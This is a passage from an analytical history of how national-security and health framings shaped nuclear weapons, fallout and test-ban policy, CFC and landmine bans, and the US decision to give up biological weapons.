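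In May 1943 the committee that supervised the project also discussed where to drop the first bomb. Its members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, reasoning that the Germans would be more likely than the Japanese to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. So fear of German expertise had helped lead the planners to favour a target other than Germany. Makhijani concedes that the evidence is fragmentary, and the meeting took place when nobody could know where the war would stand. But in April 1945 Groves wrote that Japan "was always expected to be" the target. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Makhijani fifty years later that the scientists had known of no such decision. Groves's strict compartmentalisation of information kept them from knowing, which is consistent with Hansen's argument about secrecy.

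The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. He had joined to deter Hitler, and he explains in *Rotblat Account* that this purpose ended once the Germans had evidently given up their bomb project. He had also heard Groves remark at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers, and most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide. Rotblat published this account four decades later, and Wellerstein (2012) cautions in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the usual story of his departure is too simple. Still, his colleagues' reasons match what happened. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared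 a German bomb, but by 1944 the project could keep them without that fear.

### Three attempts to change the argument

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, tried to stop an unannounced attack on Japan. The Franck Report predicted that other countries would have bombs within a few years, however much the United States kept secret. It warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and it proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Its case rested largely on national security, because American people and factories were crowded into a few large urban areas and the country would be badly exposed in a nuclear war. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director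 of Los Alamos, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

The next attempt came from inside the government. In March 1946 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson published a plan that a panel led by David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, had written with much help from Oppenheimer. The panel thought inspectors could not police national nuclear industries, since the plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe activities to nations. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant, giving other countries perhaps a year's warning.

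Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, opened his speech by asking delegates to choose "between the quick and the dead". He described a danger to the whole world, which makes the speech an early attempt at macrosecuritization. He also altered the plan so that violators would face swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

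Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would outlaw the bomb and destroy existing stocks before working out the controls. Each government wanted the other to go first. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm, and in July, during the talks, the US navy and army tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. For Stalin, the American plan meant foreign managers in Soviet mines and punishment by a body in which his rivals had a majority, while American scientists kept the knowledge of how to build the weapon. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had in any case ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

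The deadlock resembles the trust dilemma in the earlier table, and fear of a shared catastrophe did not make either government expect the other to refrain. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that sovereign states depend on the assumption that political life will go on indefinitely. Warnings that humanity's time may run out call the system of states into question, so officials tend to reinterpret the danger as something the world can live with. This may explain why both governments found a future with bombs tolerable. The quarrel over who should disarm first has a simpler explanation, which is that either government could lose by trusting the other.

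### Civilian owners, military work

The scientists won the domestic fight over who would control atomic energy. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency. Physicists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington to lobby against it, and in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put five civilians in charge of an Atomic Energy Commission, with Lilienthal as its first chairman. If the character of an agency decides what happens to a technology, the development of atomic technology should have changed then.

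The commission built bombs quickly. The American stockpile grew from about a dozen in 1947 to about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. The reason is in the act, which made the public benefits of atomic energy subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The act made the commission the sole owner of the plants that produced bomb material and required the president to approve weapons production every year. It also kept atomic information secret, with penalties up to death for passing it on in order to harm the country. The civilian commission inherited the weapons laboratories and their contractors, and its most important customer was the armed forces.

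Civilian ownership changed some things. The commission kept physical custody of the bombs, and in 1948 Truman refused the military's request to take them over. Civilians could also give advice that a war department might not have given, as the later argument over the hydrogen bomb showed. But Congress had changed the agency without changing its mission, and the mission was a better predictor of what the agency produced. Deudney's contrast between secretive military bodies and open civilian ones leaves out civilian bodies with military jobs, such as this one. The commission later had to judge the danger of fallout from its own tests.

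### The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some physicists, led by Edward Teller, called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off fusion and would have no obvious limit on its power. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for an opinion.

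The eight members present in October unanimously advised against the crash programme, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them wrote that the hydrogen bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and hoped that the United States could set an example by holding back. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to make the same pledge. The committee also argued that if the Soviet Union used the weapon, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. It recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

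The commissioners voted three to two against the crash programme, and Truman overruled them. On 31 January 1950 he met Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, for a few minutes. According to one of Acheson's aides, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, his advisers said they could, and he replied that there was no choice. The same day he announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb".

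Before anyone had built the weapon, the president heard it described both as a moral wrong and as something a rival might build. The moral objection came in writing from the people best qualified to judge the physics, but he gave more weight to the rival's capability. He may have been right about the rival. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and would have gone ahead anyway. If so, the Soviets would not have joined the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed. But the United States never offered that pledge, so nobody tested whether Stalin would refuse it.

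During the missile gap, the United States raced to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The air force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave higher figures than the army or navy, much as Bigo's account of security professionals would suggest. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the charge that the United States was falling behind.

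Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the number at between 10 and 25. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters as early as February that there was no gap in the Soviet favour. The administration expanded its missile programmes anyway, and the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles by 1967. In a speech that year McNamara admitted that better information about Soviet plans would have made so large an arsenal unnecessary. The mistaken fear of a Soviet lead had helped to start a real arms race, in which the Soviet Union built hard to catch up and passed the American number of land-based missiles around 1970.

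### Why the weapons stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines how a technology that could destroy civilisation gets adopted and then becomes hard to remove. It builds on Nathan Sears's work on threats to humanity and explains the case of nuclear weapons in two steps.

The first is disagreement at the start. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, alliances and military plans had formed around the weapons. The article treats this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar of technology David Collingridge, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do and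 has become hard to control by the time they know.

The second step is that each generation enjoys the protection of nuclear deterrence and passes most of the expected damage on to later ones. Many people believe that deterrence makes major war rarer but would lead to far greater destruction if it failed. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, to take a purely illustrative figure, a president who served for eight years would face a risk of about 8 percent, while the risk over a century would be about 63 percent. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, makes the same argument and calls deterrence a "front-loaded good". Surveys in the United States and Russia have found that people think nuclear war surprisingly likely, but earlier research suggests that they do not expect it soon. They also see no easy solution, so they worry about other things. The 2026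 article predicts the same pattern if governments ever start to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, and says it is possible for AI.

The arithmetic assumes that the annual risk stays constant. If it began at 1 percent and halved every decade, the total chance of war would never rise above about 18 percent, so defenders of deterrence can answer that the task is to keep lowering the risk. The historical half of the argument has a different weakness, which is that distrust of a rival explains the failures of 1946 and 1949 better than lock-in or ignorance does. In 1946 the United States had about nine bombs and almost no doctrine for using them, so little was locked in, but international control failed anyway. In 1949 the advisory committee understood what a hydrogen bomb would do before one existed, so ignorance of the consequences cannot explain that decision. Lock-in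 is a more convincing explanation of the decades that followed. It also applies to 1949 in one respect, because the laboratories, plants and commission that would make the hydrogen bomb already existed as a result of the atomic bomb.

### Without the letter

Einstein wrote in 1950 that he would never have "moved a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail. CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019) repeats this remark and the claim that his letter to Roosevelt triggered the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that the letter mattered so much, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway, and the committee did not lead directly to the bomb. He adds that after the war officials slipped copies of the letter into early printings of the government's account of the project, since few people would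 argue if a famous pacifist had thought the bomb necessary.

The story of a race has been useful in the same way. Considine's *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics* (2022) surveys academic and popular histories of the project and finds that their three core themes are "a race against time", the inevitability of the weapon, and the brilliance of a few men. She argues that retelling the story this way narrows what people now think is possible in nuclear politics. Such retelling is also a reason to trust documents from 1939 to 1945 more than later memories of why people acted.

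Without the British work, the result would have changed more. Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 if matters had stayed where the Uranium Committee left them. But the British work itself began with two refugees' fear of Hitler, so fear of a rival was still among the early causes. Physicists in several countries were close to fission in 1938, and the MAUD Committee's reasoning about decisive weapons would have appealed to any great power in peacetime. The fear of Germany therefore probably brought the bomb forward by some years and made governments willing to pay for it in the middle of a war.

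The same fear spread to the Soviet Union, where the American programme, begun as protection against Germany, became the main reason to build a bomb. The Department of Energy's historians think that British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Stalin approved a modest project during the war and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. For their first test, Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium bomb from stolen designs.

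Comparing Britain and Canada comes closer to testing the effect of the national-security label itself. Both took part in the wartime project and then faced the Soviet Union under American protection. The Atomic Energy Act cut off the exchange of atomic information even with allies, which left the British to choose between depending on the United States and starting their own programme. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued in 1946 that Britain must have a bomb with a Union Jack on it, and the government decided the following January to build one. Canada had uranium, a wartime reactor and trained scientists, but its government told parliament in December 1945 that it had no intention of making bombs. Canada was poorer and had less industry to spare, so the comparison is uneven. But the two countries had the same enemy, and British ministers talked a good deal about their country's standing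 with Washington.

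## What have health and environmental framings limited, and what did they leave alone?

The Atomic Energy Commission built and tested the American nuclear stockpile, and for much of the 1950s it also told Americans whether the tests were safe. Many people came to see the bombs both as protection against the Soviet Union and as a source of radioactive contamination in their children's milk. The argument over fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air, is therefore a rare case of one technology being framed as both a security matter and a health threat.

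### Fallout and the milk supply

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for the United Nations. Planners had expected about 6 megatons, but the explosion yielded 15, a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) collects government papers on what followed. Fallout made islanders on nearby atolls gravely ill, and officials took two days to move them. It also reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. The boat had been 14 miles outside the navy's declared danger area. The navy had set the area's boundary to keep information from enemy nations, not to protect health.

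Officials went on treating the accident as a security matter. American specialists refused, for security reasons, to tell Japanese doctors what the ash on the boat contained, and the embassy in Tokyo asked whether any of the crew had communist relatives. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer. The United States called their suggestions reasonable but defended the tests as serving "general peace and security", and told the islanders they had no medical reason to expect lasting harm. Many of them later developed thyroid disease. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, the American military's Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it because they thought the Soviet Union could wipe out the American lead by breaking an agreement to stop.

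*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the commission publicly denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics. But in November 1954 the head of its biology division reported to its advisers that the spring's tests had given everyone in the United States a dose of radioactive iodine, and he advised against using milk from heavily contaminated areas. The commission was also secretly collecting human tissue. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) puts the collection at more than 1,500 samples, many of them from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The agency that needed the tests to continue thus held the best evidence of a health hazard, and critics had to gather their own.

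They concentrated on strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions with a half-life of 28 years. It resembles calcium, so the body stores it in bones and teeth. Fallout lands on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. A tooth crown keeps the strontium it absorbed while forming, so the strontium in a milk tooth reflects what a mother and her baby consumed around the time of birth.

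In August 1958 Herman Kalckar, a biologist at the National Institutes of Health, proposed that health agencies everywhere collect milk teeth and measure them. That December the St Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group that worked with scientists at Washington University, began asking parents for teeth. Schools, churches, dentists and scout groups helped, and the committee eventually received about 320,000. Each child got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The US Public Health Service helped pay for the laboratory work, so one part of the government was funding evidence against the activities of another part.

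Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published its first results in *Science* in late 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* drew on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Strontium-90 in the incisors of bottle-fed children more than tripled, from 0.188 picocuries (a tiny unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium in those born in late 1951 to 0.588 in those born in late 1954. In 1963 the survey's chemist, Harold Rosenthal, reported a sevenfold increase between 1951 and 1957. The largest reported increase, 20 to 80 times between 1950 and 1963, was not published until 1969, so it cannot have influenced the treaty. The survey measured exposure, not disease. Its organisers had wanted to follow the children's health for ten or fifteen years but could not test single teeth accurately enough.

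Linus Pauling, a chemist who had won the Nobel Prize in 1954, supplied the argument about disease. In an account published by the Academy of Achievement, he recalls giving a talk in St Louis and then drafting a petition with two other professors, one of them Barry Commoner, a biologist who became the main organiser of the local campaign. The copy at Oregon State University shows that Pauling submitted it to the United Nations on 13 January 1958 with 9,234 other scientists. In the passages quoted in Ynetnews' *The scientist who tried to save the world*, the scientists warn that each test harms people all over the world and will lead to more "seriously defective children" in later generations. They also argue, on security grounds, that governments could still agree on control while only three powers had the weapons.

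In Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), Pauling estimates that one large test would kill 15,000 unborn children, and that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people already living. The commission's defenders answered that the dose to any one person was tiny. Pauling had multiplied a tiny risk by the population of the world, so the dispute was over whether a very small dose does proportionately small harm or none at all. Later estimates of the death toll differ widely. A tentative government study completed in 2001 suggested that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths, while the economist Keith Meyers estimated in 2017 that the Nevada tests alone led to between 395,000 and 695,000.

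### The treaty that moved testing underground

President Eisenhower was interested in a halt to nuclear testing partly because the protests were hurting his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 and began negotiations in Geneva on a ban on all nuclear tests.

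The talks stalled over verification. An explosion in the open air can be detected from abroad because the wind carries the debris to other countries, which can collect it. An underground explosion may produce little more than a tremor that looks like a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but Nikita Khrushchev regarded them as spies. He later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. By the end of 1962 he was willing to accept two or three inspections a year, while the Kennedy administration thought eight to ten would be enough and Kennedy would have considered five. As in Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare, the Soviet Union could not prove that it was complying without revealing more than it wanted to.

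Secrecy also distorted the technical argument. At the end of 1958, air force analysts reported that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva experts had assumed, which would make a hidden test harder to detect. The Soviet delegation correctly disputed this, and some air force scientists also had doubts. But the work was so classified that years passed before a review found the error. By then, Washington had demanded more inspections, partly because of the mistaken figures.

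The solution both sides eventually accepted came from the weapons establishment. In January 1959 John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and permitting them underground until governments agreed on how to verify a wider ban. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him this was politically impossible. A few months later Eisenhower offered the Soviets a similar ban, which they rejected. Testing resumed in September 1961, and in 1962 the world's nuclear powers set off 178 explosions, the most in any year. After Khrushchev agreed to a limited ban in the summer of 1963, negotiators in Moscow finished the text in 12 days. They could work that quickly because leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, forbids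 tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that the country could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". In the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, they called a complete ban without adequate inspection incompatible with national security but accepted that a limited one needed no inspectors. The Senate would probably have rejected a treaty they opposed. To win the Senate over, Kennedy's September *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) promised that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward", that the weapons laboratories would stay strong, and that the country would be ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets cheated. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

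Kennedy kept the promise about underground testing. The table uses yearly counts from Fedchenko, *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Country | Above ground, to end of 1963 | Above ground, 1964–2016 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, 1964–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
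| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

The above-ground category includes a few underwater tests, and the American figure also includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested only underground.

The three countries that signed the test ban treaty in Moscow had set off 457 nuclear explosions above ground by the end of 1963 and none afterwards. Underground, they set off 136 by the end of 1963 and another 1,199 afterwards. American testing became more frequent, averaging about 45 explosions a year from 1964 to 1970, all underground, compared with about 24 a year in all settings from 1951 to 1958. The treaty did make the largest explosions impractical, since nobody could bury a bomb like the 50-megaton one the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health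 success, but they also conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty largely ended most people's exposure to new fallout, but it did not stop all radioactive releases. Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* found that strontium-90 in St Louis milk peaked at 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964, as debris from the last big tests settled, and fell to about 9 by 1967. After that it hardly fell at all, and Rosenthal inferred that new strontium was still reaching the environment. France and China, which had refused to sign the treaty, were testing in the atmosphere during those years. Many underground explosions also vented radioactive material into the air, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

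Fear of fallout was one of several reasons for the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano give it a key role. They report that Kennedy's science adviser discussed the tooth results with him, and they quote Commoner's recollection that parents who knew how to spell "strontium 90" besieged the Senate with letters. But Commoner had organised the campaign, and Mangano runs a group that still uses the teeth for research, so both had reason to rate the survey highly. The declassified papers show Kennedy at least as worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, which he called the greatest possible danger. He also hoped that a ban would isolate China, as did Khrushchev, who had quarrelled with Beijing. In his *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy argued that the agreement would both strengthen national security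 and reduce the danger of fallout.

Fear of fallout explains which settings the ban covered better than concern about the spread of weapons does. A ban that allowed underground testing made little sense if proliferation was the only concern, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that it would stop a determined newcomer. But verification could also explain the choice. Governments banned the tests that they could monitor from outside, and the debris that made atmospheric tests harmful also made them easy to detect. The historical record is not enough to fully separate the two causes.

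The French case offers a little more evidence, because France never signed the treaty and so was not bound by the bargain over inspections. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout from its Pacific tests, and in 1974 France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. It began testing underground in the Pacific the next year and continued until 1996. Like the treaty, this pressure, which was largely about contamination, changed where a government tested without ending its weapons programme. The treaty that would also ban underground tests has been open for signature since 1996. According to the Arms Control Association, it had not entered into force by October 2025 because nine of the states that must ratify it had not done so.

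### Ozone

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were endangering the ozone layer. Manufacturers valued CFCs because they do not burn, poison people or react with much. Molina and Rowland reasoned that such stable gases would drift intact up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

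Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer, so a problem in atmospheric chemistry became a health problem. By a rule of thumb, each 1 percent of ozone lost would let through about 2 percent more of the harmful light. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that without controls, Americans alive then or born by 2075 would get more than 150 million extra skin cancers, about 3 million of them fatal. By that estimate, the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries did nothing. This matches the second row of the earlier two-state table, where harm at home is enough to make a government refrain.

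American consumers began to avoid CFC sprays in the 1970s, and the government banned most of them in 1978. Companies kept using CFCs in refrigeration and foam and as industrial solvents. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause. Some members of the Reagan administration wanted to limit only people's exposure to the sun. The press reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, and he was ridiculed.

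The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited production instead. It required industrial countries to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze both for halons, related gases used to fight fires. Later amendments turned the cuts into phase-outs, which took effect in industrial countries in 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs. Developing countries got about ten more years and a fund to help them pay for the change. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and this limit on access supported the limits on production. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

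Substitutes made this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The threat of limits helped produce the replacements that made stricter limits affordable. It also helped that a company with better chemists than its rivals could expect to do well in the new market.

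The armed forces used these gases too. Halon put out fires in tanks, aircraft and ships without harming the crew, and the US Navy cooled some of its vessels with a CFC. The protocol restricts the production and consumption of new material but allows the use of existing stock, so the Pentagon built up a reserve of recovered halon and CFCs for uses that had no replacement. Congress also gave the president the power to exempt some of these substances for national security if no adequate substitute existed. The military did change some of its practices. Its specifications had effectively required electronics manufacturers to clean circuit boards with a CFC solvent, and the Defense Department rewrote them after engineers showed that other methods worked.

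### Landmines

Surgeons working for the International Committee of the Red Cross treated people injured by anti-personnel mines in Afghanistan, Cambodia and elsewhere. A buried mine usually tears off a foot or leg and drives soil and bits of shoe into what remains, so a patient needs several operations, a lot of blood and, for a growing child, a series of new artificial limbs. In the early 1990s Robin Coupland and other Red Cross surgeons began to describe these injuries in medical journals as a pattern with a common cause. The organisation called the injuries an epidemic and estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. Doctors normally respond to an epidemic by removing its source, and in 1994 the Red Cross called for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

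It also addressed the military argument. Its 1996 review of 26 conflicts concluded that mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome and that armies rarely laid them the way their manuals required. Senior officers from several countries endorsed the review. The campaign therefore used medical evidence and also tried to persuade governments that mines were less useful than they had thought.

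Governments first tried to limit people's exposure to landmines. In 1996 the parties to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons agreed that mines should be detectable and that some should self-destruct after a set time. Canada thought this too weak and invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the United Nations, where a few reluctant powers could not block it. More than 120 states signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. It forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they have since destroyed more than 55 million. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier sets off by hand.

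The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and both Koreas did not join the convention banning anti-personnel mines. President Clinton's negotiators had sought an exception for the Korean border but did not get it. The ban still influenced some states that did not join, and the United States stopped producing the mines in 1997. In November 2024 it agreed to send some from its stocks to Ukraine, a party to the convention that was facing Russian mines on a huge scale.

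In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wrote that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed more freedom to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced soon afterwards that it also planned to leave. A state may withdraw on six months' notice, and the last of the five withdrawals, Poland's, took effect in February 2026. Polish officials had already said that they intended to make the mines again, for the first time since the Cold War. The convention does not let a country at war withdraw until the war ends, so Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the convention does not provide for.

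None of these governments disputed the surgeons' evidence that had led to the ban, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed how they weighed it. The ministers promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war, in effect returning from a limit on making mines to a limit on exposure to them. This partly supports the claim that security framing leads to production. But the ministers changed their language because the danger had grown, and they might have wanted the mines under any framing.

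The five countries were also among the more hesitant members. The three Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, after every other EU member. Norway also borders Russia, but it had championed the ban and signed in 1997, and in 2025 it said it would stay in. The health framing held better in a government that had made the ban part of its foreign policy than in governments that had joined late and reluctantly. The ban on atmospheric testing has proved more durable, even though the Soviet Union and the United States went through far more dangerous crises after 1963 than Finland did after 2012. Their weapons laboratories could do most of the testing they needed underground, so they had little reason to press for a return to open-air tests.

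### Limits on what states could spare

Campaigners against nuclear weapons followed the landmine campaign in emphasising humanitarian harm. From 2013 governments held three conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and harvests, and the Red Cross testified that no aid organisation could cope with the aftermath. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, testing, possessing and threatening to use them. It came into force in 2021 and has more than 70 parties. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined, and nearly all of the allies that rely on American weapons stayed away from the negotiations. The treaty may strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons, but so far it limits only states that had already given them up or never had them.

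These outcomes fit the theory that a technology's usefulness determines whether states give it up. States gave up CFC spray cans completely, landmines where their armies could do without them, and atmospheric nuclear tests once they could test underground, but they kept nuclear weapons. Armed forces got exemptions where they lacked a replacement, as with halon fire suppressants in tanks.

The Soviet record from 1963 is hard to explain with this theory. The United States had carried out 132 underground tests before the treaty took effect, so it gave up one established method but still had another. The Soviet Union had carried out only 2, against 219 above ground, so it gave up the method it had used for almost all its tests. Part of the explanation is that it had set off 136 explosions above ground in 1961 and 1962 and still had plenty of data to analyse. It also learned to test underground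 quickly, with 9 tests in 1964 and 14 in 1965. But a government that cared only about usefulness would have had good reason to build up its underground programme first.

Whether a state can give up a technology also depends partly on the campaign against it. DuPont resumed its search for CFC substitutes when regulation became likely, and once it was asked to check, the Pentagon found that it did not need its cleaning solvent. Finland had relied on mines to defend its border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, but it destroyed about a million of them by 2015 and began buying other weapons to fill the gap. The usefulness of mines alone would predict Finland's decision ten years later to leave the mine ban treaty, but not its earlier decision to destroy them.

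## Has a national-security argument ever produced restraint?

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His officials had studied the question in secret as a matter of defence policy, and most had concluded that the weapons added nothing to American security. Nixon's decision is the best counterexample to the idea that a national-security framing gets dangerous technologies built.

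### The American programme

The United States began work on biological weapons during the Second World War, when it feared that Germany and Japan were preparing them. A Department of the Army history of the programme quotes an early argument for great secrecy and for a civilian agency to run the work, because the public might otherwise become "unduly exercised" over the idea that the War Department meant to use disease to attack. The same passage includes the argument that nobody could prepare a proper defence without studying the means of attack, which people still made after the weapons were gone.

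By 1969 the army had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. It stocked lethal agents such as anthrax, others that would disable people for days or weeks, and fungi that destroy crops. Living agents decay in storage, so the army had to keep replacing them, at a cost of $800,000 a year for sixteen tons of wheat rust.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, also describes the tests. Researchers blew the bacteria that cause Q fever, a disabling infection, over vaccinated volunteers strapped to chairs in the Utah desert. Others dropped light bulbs full of stand-in microbes in the New York subway. Few outsiders knew what the program cost. A chronology by CBW Events quotes a 1969 complaint that the money had been impossible to trace since 1964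 because the Defense Department scattered it through its budget under uninformative headings. The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966) put combined spending on chemical and biological weapons at about $200 million a year.

### A weapon for weaker states

The Meselson in that headline was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the government's new arms control agency. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with the newsletter Statecraft, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick and asking about a tall building with false windows. A colonel told him that the army made anthrax spores there, because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop. The United States could afford strategic weapons that almost no other country could, so it was in its interest to keep them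 "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us", and an American programme would show everyone else how to make cheap ones.

Meselson made the other half of the argument to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in a closed session on 30 April 1969. *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* includes his explanation that people who inhale a germ take a day or more to fall ill and that germs do not damage missiles, so a nuclear power under biological attack could still fire everything it had. He called biological weapons "useless and foolish" among nuclear powers, but said they held certain advantages for poor or small countries without nuclear weapons.

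Senator Stuart Symington was not sure, pointing out that a submarine could spread germs without the noise of an explosion and that the victim might never learn who had done it. An enemy might also attack crops, he said. Meselson granted that smaller attacks were realistic and limited his claim to major threats between nuclear powers.

He also said that nobody could be certain the weapons would work, since a bacterium in a human lung may kill or do nothing. This unreliability seems slightly at odds with the fear that the weapons will make weak states strong, but a government with no nuclear weapons might accept a gamble that a nuclear power has no reason to take.

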